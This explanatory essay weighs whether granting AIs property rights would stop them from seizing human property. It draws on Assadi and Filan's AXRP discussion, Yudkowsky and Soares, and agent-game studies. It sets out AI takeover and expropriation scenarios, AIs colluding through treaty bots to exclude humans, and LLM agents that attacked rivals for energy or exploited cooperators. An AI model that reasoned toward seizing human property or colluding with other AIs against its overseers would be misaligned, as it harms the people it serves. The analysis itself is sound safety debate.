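Salib and Goldstein's answer depends heavily on the assumption that AIs without rights would attack. Some AIs might not want to, and humans might be able to control others for a long time. Giving property to those AIs could create a new danger. Salib and Goldstein think this risk is small for weak systems. They argue that if a little money would make an AI dangerous, it could probably have got that money without rights, for example by persuading people to help it.

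### Whether AIs would believe the promise

War remains possible in the model even with trade, because each side still does best by attacking if it expects the other to attack. When a lasting trade relationship is worth 6,000 to each side, an AI should trade only if it thinks humans are more than 50% likely to do the same. When the relationship is worth 10,000, that threshold falls to about 17%.

Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak. Humans could make weak AIs work for nothing, so paying them would be an expensive way to show good intentions. But humans could also easily withdraw the rights then, and they would have a reason to do so if they expected AIs to become much stronger. Humans would then be in the position of Fearon's declining power, which attacks before its rival can grow.

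In Haiti, a broken promise ended in war and a massacre. France had abolished slavery in 1794, but in 1802 Napoleon sent an army to Saint-Domingue, as Haiti was then called, and restored slavery in another colony, Guadeloupe. When the news reached Saint-Domingue, a general uprising followed, and Jean-Jacques Dessalines, who had been serving with the French, joined it. In 1804 he ordered the killing of the remaining French. Assadi uses this massacre as a warning about denying people rights, but the people who fought the war had their freedom to lose, and they fought because they no longer trusted France to respect it.

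### What an AI might want

Property can restrain an AI only if the AI wants something that property can get it. Assadi concedes that an AI with the desires of the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer would probably rebel whatever rights it had. He is more hopeful about an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, a standard example in writing about AI risk. That AI could take a job and spend its wages on paperclips, which might get it more paperclips than a risky war would.

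The paperclip AI is easy to satisfy because paperclips are for sale. But an AI might instead want to run the government, or to stop humans from ever changing its goals, and humans are unlikely to sell it either of those at any price. Money is also of little use to an AI that cares only about finishing today's task. If an AI expects its developers to replace it next month, its savings give it a reason to behave only if it cares what the money will buy after it is gone.

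## Would AIs that own property leave human property alone?

Assadi's argument is about a hypothetical future in which AIs have had property rights for decades, do all the useful work and own most of the wealth, while humans live on income from the land and companies they still own. In February 2026, he and Filan discussed on AXRP whether AIs in that world would have any reason to leave human property alone.

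Assadi expects companies to make the first AIs share human goals, but he thinks later generations may drift from those goals. Property rights would then have to protect humans without the help of shared goals. In the seizure condition, c would be low because humans could do little to defend themselves. Humans would also sell nothing that AIs needed. Their safety would depend on whether AIs feared for their own property and how much a seizure would reduce work and investment among AIs.

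### The obsolescence ladder

Assadi imagines three kinds of AI working alongside each other, A, B and C, with C the most capable and humans less capable than all three. Suppose the B and C AIs take everything humans own because humans no longer produce anything. The A AIs are still useful, but newer models will eventually make them obsolete, leaving them with savings and no work, as humans were. They therefore have a reason to object to the seizure now, and so do the B AIs if they expect to become obsolete too.

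The best AIs might lose by seizing human property even if nobody could ever take theirs. They employ weaker AIs and trade with them, and Assadi thinks these workers would strike or demand higher pay if a seizure frightened them. In Filan's imagined economy, the best AIs do 60% of the work and weaker ones do 40%. Suppose the best AIs pay the weaker ones $40 billion a year, and human property yields $5 billion a year. If the weaker AIs obtained a raise of more than one-eighth after a seizure, the extra pay would exceed the $5 billion a year that the best AIs gained from the property.

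Filan replied that the best AIs could remove the weaker ones too and run copies of themselves on their computers. Conquest might tempt AIs more than it tempted the Americans who conquered Alaska, because the Americans could not fill the land with copies of themselves. Assadi answered that AIs who saw an attack coming could destroy their own computers, which are easier to break than land. He added that small, cheap models may always be best for simple, repetitive jobs, so the best AIs would have to replace any they removed. However, the best AIs could build replacements that owned no property.

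### Who expects to become useless?

Filan's main objection to the ladder is that AIs could draw the line between owners who produce something and owners who don't. That line is clear, and it would protect an A AI for as long as the AI works. Assadi replies that the AI will eventually stop working, as humans do when they retire.

The risk of someday losing its own property under a rule that allows taking from useless owners restrains only an AI that expects to have savings when newer models replace it. An AI that wants paperclips could spend all its wages on them every year and have no savings when it is replaced. It would then lose only the paperclips that somebody could still take away.

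Upgrades might also keep A AIs useful indefinitely. Assadi asked why humans couldn't be upgraded too. Filan thought AIs would be easier to upgrade because engineers can design them for it, whereas human brains didn't evolve to be upgraded. Assadi replied that upgrading humans could be worthwhile even if it were much more expensive, because so much property would be at stake. But if Filan is right and the difference is large enough, AIs could take property from everyone who can't be upgraded without ever expecting to join that group, just as white Virginians could rely on their ancestry to protect them.

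The ladder also works badly if everyone knows which generation of AIs will be the last. Filan suggested that progress might stop one day, when nobody could get any more out of each atom. If everyone knows that the C AIs will never become obsolete, the C AIs can take the savings of owners who are no longer useful without fearing for their own. The B AIs then expect to lose their savings eventually, however they treat earlier owners, so sparing humans gains them nothing. The A AIs can reason in the same way. In Salib and Goldstein's model, trade between humans and AIs unravels for a similar reason when both sides know when it will end.

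Assadi replied that demand would keep changing even if technology stopped advancing. The AIs best at making one year's fashionable bracelets might not be best at making the next year's. If no AI could be sure of staying useful, the reasoning above would have no certain starting point. But a small chance of going out of fashion restrains an AI much less than the near certainty of becoming obsolete.

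### One small breach

Filan also worried about a chain reaction. Even if taking all human property were irrational for every AI, each might have, say, a 0.5% chance of taking some of it. If n AIs act independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is about 39% for 100 AIs and 99% for 1,000. The ladder requires many AIs of different kinds, and a larger number makes a first breach more likely.

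Assadi agreed that once expropriation had started, the other AIs would have less reason to hold back. He hoped that AIs would police each other, because a thief among them would endanger the whole property system. If they forced the thief to return what it took and pay a fine, other owners might feel safer than before.

But policing has the same free-rider problem as limiting the catch of whales, which nineteenth-century whalers never managed to do. Suppose punishing a thief costs $1,000 and is worth $100 to each of 1,000 equally rich AIs. The total benefit is $100,000, but no AI would pay for the punishment alone. They would need courts and police that everyone paid for, as humans have now. Assadi's proposal would let AIs inherit those institutions, which is better than starting from nothing, but the institutions would protect humans only if AIs wanted them to.

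### Caution and taxes

In the online debate about AIs and human property, one participant argued that firm property rights can last when nobody knows who will be powerful later and owners either fear losses or gain a great deal from investment, trade and specialisation. A critic asked how cautious the AIs would have to be, and guessed that they might roughly follow the Kelly rule. A gambler following this rule values every doubling of his wealth equally, so he will not risk losing nearly everything for a small gain.

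It is possible to work out what difference such caution would make. Suppose AIs own everything that humans don't, seize the human share at no cost and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Suppose also that a later seizure would take 99% of its victim's wealth. The table shows how large the added risk of being that victim must be before an AI loses by joining:

| Humans' share of all wealth | AI that considers only its average wealth | AI that follows the Kelly rule |
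|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 15% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.2% |

Other things equal, humans would therefore be safer if they owned a small share of property, because AIs would gain less by seizing it. But seizing a small share might frighten other owners less. The calculation also assumes that an AI would risk its own property by joining the seizure, which the critic doubted.

The critic expected AIs to take property through taxes instead of seizing it openly. Suppose a retired woman owns land worth $1 million, which earns her $40,000 a year, and she needs $30,000 to live. A yearly land tax of 1% leaves her just enough. A tax of 3% leaves her $10,000, so she has to sell some land every year until she has none. An AI with the same land pays the same tax, but it also has wages to help cover it.

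Such a tax might alarm other owners no more than West Germany's postwar levy did. AIs would need political power to impose it, and Assadi's proposal covers wages, property and contracts, not votes. But if they owned most of the world's wealth, they could probably influence laws without voting.

Another participant replied that others could later do the same to the AIs that had voted for the tax, and that humans tolerate groups such as the Amish. The critic thought old people keep their savings today because young people expect to retire, love their parents, and would find it hard to organise against the old. In the critic's view, only the difficulty of organising would protect humans from AIs, and much smarter AIs would soon overcome it. Assadi's ladder, if it works, would give AIs the equivalent of expecting to retire.

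### Property only for AIs

Assadi considers three alternatives to the existing property system: only AIs may own property, only AIs with superhuman coordination abilities may own it, or a single dominant AI owns everything.

He doubts that AIs would choose the first of these because he sees no reason for them to unite against humans. Conflicts might instead be between mixed groups of humans and AIs, such as two rival companies with human shareholders and AI workers. Once humans no longer mattered economically, AIs might fight other AIs. He doesn't expect AIs to form an alien culture either, since he finds the values of most leading models closer to his own than the average person's are. But he thinks that if humans denied rights to all AIs, the line between humans and AIs would become an obvious dividing line for conflict.

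In the online debate, someone compared AIs to lawyers and accountants, who could in theory use their skill with contracts to take everything their clients own but settle for protecting their professions and charging more. A critic replied that lawyers are not smarter than everyone else, don't outnumber their clients and don't control the army. AIs might have all three advantages, and humans would then be unable to resist them. The comparison does suggest that AIs could take a good deal of human wealth by charging high prices, without seizing anything.

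Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a stronger case that AIs could agree on a property rule that excludes humans. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the book's online supplement, they imagine two AIs agreeing on what belongs to each of them. Neither would have to accept that most of the Earth belongs to humans if humans could not put up much of a fight.

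Yudkowsky and Soares think one AI would not see another as a thief for robbing humans, just as you would not call a man a thief for taking eggs from a hen in his own barn. An AI could reliably respect other AIs' property and still take ours. This is an argument against the premise that each party treats a seizure as evidence about its own safety.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. The mice choose by running over a board with options written on it, and the human residents must obey. Yudkowsky and Soares can't say when or how this arrangement would end, but they expect the humans to end up with almost all the power. They think human ownership of most of the world would be just as unstable among superhuman AIs.

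Assadi's answer to such comparisons is that animals can't understand an offer. He borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, who argued that people would gladly hire ants to clean pipes if they could explain the job. Humans understand property and contracts, even if AIs develop more complicated arrangements of their own. A man who sells ice cream on a beach doesn't understand how Amazon organises itself, and Amazon does not take his cart. (The ice-cream seller also has police, courts and a vote.)

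People's inability to communicate with mice explains why they don't hire mice better than it explains why they would take the city from mice. The city's residents have no reason to expect ever to be in the position of mice. If AIs expect to become as helpless as humans are, they have a reason for restraint that the residents lack.

Filan tested this reasoning by applying it to pigs. People who expect AIs to become much more capable than humans might spare pigs in the hope that AIs would later spare people. Assadi replied that most people have never thought about this, whereas AIs will know that better AIs are coming. Assadi added that animals don't respect one another's lives. But Filan pointed out that most people who work on AI risk aren't vegetarians either. They know the argument and apparently don't find it strong enough to change what they eat.

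### How language models treat owners and thieves

Nobody can yet observe a society of AIs with savings to protect, but researchers can test whether language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, recognise ownership and object when someone wrongs a third party.

In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 108 people in China and 24 versions of language models to settle 42 ownership disputes by dividing 100 points among the claimants. In one dispute, a person uncovers a piece of amber, but a wave carries it off before she can pick it up, and a second person later finds and takes it. People typically gave the second person all 100 points. One group of models gave him about 70, and another gave him about 40.

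Across all the disputes, the models' answers resembled people's answers about as closely as people's answers resembled each other's. The models' answers resembled one another even more closely. This similarity might help AIs agree on a rule of ownership, but they could as easily agree on a new rule as on the existing one.

Xiao and colleagues also compared disputes in which other people did or did not recognise a later holder as the owner. The models gave the holder 16 points more when others recognised him, while human participants gave him about 4 points fewer. The disputes differed in other ways, so recognition may not explain the whole gap. If recognition does matter that much to AIs, human ownership could be secure while most AIs acknowledged it but collapse quickly once they stopped.

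Other researchers have tested whether models will pay to punish someone who treats a stranger unfairly. In a typical game, one player splits money with another, and an observer can give up some of its own money to cancel the first player's earnings. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) ran this game with five models and found that several punished about as often as people do.

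Punishing can also improve the observer's reputation. In simulations for *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), 64.8% of AI agents punished a selfish player when others could see it, compared with 48.9% when nobody could. Both results could support Assadi's argument, since some agents apparently punished to look trustworthy and nearly half punished even without that reason. But the games involved selfishness rather than theft, and the victim was an ordinary participant, so they don't show whether an AI would punish another AI for robbing someone it regarded the way people regard hens.

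*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) also found that some models, in a game where players contributed to a common fund, punished the most generous contributors more. They did this from the first round, before they had anything to retaliate for, and allowing punishment slightly reduced contributions. *PAVE* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which agents could join a group that punished free-riders or one that didn't. Agents using GPT-4o, an older model, chose the group with punishment and cooperated, while models trained to reason step by step chose the other group and exploited it. More capable AIs may therefore be less willing to support a system that restrains them.

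In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), pairs of agents ran short of the energy they needed to survive, and each could attack the other to take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the instructions called the situation a game. Five other models never attacked. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, so there may have been as few as six trials per condition. Even so, the large effect of one change in wording is a reason not to treat these results as evidence of fixed attitudes to property.

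A model's behaviour can also depend on which other models surround it. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days. Four towns each used a single company's model, and the fifth used a mixture. The agents could pass laws with 70% of the vote, including laws to redistribute credits or delete an agent. Some towns governed themselves stably, while another lost its entire population. The same models behaved differently in the mixed town. There was only one town of each kind, so chance might explain some of these differences, but they suggest that a model's behaviour among its own copies is a poor guide to its behaviour in a mixed economy.

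*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) raises the more basic problem that researchers often infer that agents have developed a norm when they start to behave alike, without measuring what the agents expect of each other. Assadi's argument depends on those expectations. If an AI leaves human property alone because its training taught it not to steal, its restraint is not evidence that it fears its own property will be taken next.

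### Property only for AIs that can trust each other

AIs could seize human property with little fear if they could prove to one another that they would stop there. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs might do this by inspecting each other's minds, by redesigning themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy, or by having two AIs oversee the construction of a third that represented them both. Humans couldn't join such deals, because they couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. Such a proof would bring q in the seizure condition close to zero for every AI that could check it.

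Assadi answers that intelligence alone doesn't remove the obstacles Fearon described, private information and commitment problems. Sharing code would help less than people imagine, because a modern AI is a neural network, a vast set of numbers adjusted by training, and even the AI itself can't tell from them what it will do.

He finds the jointly built AI, which he calls a "treaty bot", more intriguing. But one builder could hide a flaw in it that a less capable partner might not notice. The ladder applies here too, because A AIs that couldn't check a treaty bot built by C AIs would have as much reason as humans to distrust it.

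Filan thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans had already discovered every great advance in coordination. AIs might, for example, accurately simulate a business partner to see whether he would cheat. Assadi replied that AIs could simulate humans too, perhaps by training a model on data about them. Simulating another AI might take far fewer resources, but he thought this gave AIs a reason not to hire humans, but not enough reason to rob them.

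Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested what happens when AI agents play games by writing programs that their opponents can read. They first asked language models to read a short program's code and predict whether the program would cooperate throughout ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right about 88% of the time. Agents then wrote programs to play against each other. They told some agents to earn as much as possible, some to do so without exploiting anyone, and some to deceive when it helped.

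In a simulation where the more successful kinds of agent spread, populations of honest cooperators and populations of deceivers were both stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, agents that simply pursued the highest score displaced both kinds. Readable plans therefore didn't guarantee cooperation, even with programs far simpler than a neural network.

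*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) studies a situation closer to that of a defenceless owner. Players write their strategies in ordinary language. One player controls a sum of money, reads the other's strategy, and either splits the money equally or keeps it all. The players then swap roles. A language model works out what each strategy implies. Among nine strategies, always keeping the money came last, and the most successful one shared only with players who would share with it.

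Two other strategies depended on how an opponent treated third parties. "Cooperation coalition" took from anyone who shared with takers, including players who shared with everyone. "Chivalry" treated each opponent as that opponent would treat a player who always shared, so it took from anyone who exploited these defenceless players. In this game, a player loses about five times as much when someone refuses to share with it as it gains by taking everything from someone else. Exploiting the defenceless is therefore profitable only if they outnumber their protectors by more than about five to one.

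Glass then simulated populations in which the more successful strategies spread quickly. Players who always shared died out in about 80% of the simulations, which started from 2,000 random mixtures of strategies, and survived under Chivalry's protection in the rest. Players who could punish each other cooperated in both outcomes, so openness among the strong did not determine whether the weak survived. Human rentiers differ from these victims, whom the coalition punished for sharing with takers, but the result supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that AIs could be trustworthy to each other without sparing anyone else.

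### A single dominant AI

Assadi concedes that his argument fails if one AI can defeat humanity by itself and produce everything it needs, because no other AI would be left to become alarmed. He expects the argument would also fail for a well-coordinated society of AIs that quickly outgrew the rest of the economy.

He thinks a gradual change is much more likely. AIs are good at different things from humans. In January 2026 he noted that models could solve olympiad mathematics problems but still struggled to book a flight. So he expects a long period in which AIs and humans need each other. AIs would acquire savings and contracts under human law during that period, and would be stuck with that system afterwards.

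A rapid change could come from AIs improving their own software. Assadi uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. Suppose AIs do all the research, on a fixed number of chips, and work faster in proportion to their software's efficiency. If r is 2 and total research takes a year to double, the next doubling takes six months and the one after that three, so in the model infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes about 41% longer than the last, and progress slows.

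Assadi thinks there is perhaps a 50% chance that r has recently been above 1. But recent progress also relied on more chips and data. In a sudden explosion, AIs would have to use the chips that already existed and produce their own data, which he thinks would make research less productive. He puts the chance of such an explosion at 5–10%.

AI progress in 2026 was fast. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that an AI can complete with 50% success, based on how long they take a skilled person. In "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026), METR estimated that this length had doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates put the recent doubling time at about four months.

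These figures don't show that an explosion has begun. Epoch AI's index of the best models' abilities rose at a fairly steady 14 or 15 points a year after 2024. Companies also kept buying many more chips, so we can't tell from these figures how quickly software would improve without them. On this evidence, there is less time for a gradual transition than Assadi might want, but the evidence doesn't rule one out.

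Yudkowsky and Soares describe another way to end up with a single owner, in which several AIs build one successor to pursue their combined goals, or merge their minds to avoid the losses from competition. This could happen even if progress is slow. They don't claim to know that one AI will dominate, but they think a plan that depends on several AIs having trouble coordinating is flawed from the start.

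Assadi told AXRP that if AIs had property rights, the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement would be about 5–10%, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. He attributed much of the remaining risk to a single AI that improves very quickly, so his estimate depends on how likely such rapid improvement is. Suppose, for illustration, that rapid improvement would end in catastrophe 80% of the time and a gradual transition 2% of the time. The total risk would be about 8% if the chance of rapid improvement were 7.5%, and about 33% if it were 40%, even though AIs own property in both cases.

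Assadi's estimate also allows for smaller losses. He expects wars and revolutions to continue, and some people to lose their property in them. If humans fought AIs and lost, he thinks they might end up like the Cherokees, with less than they were due but still something.
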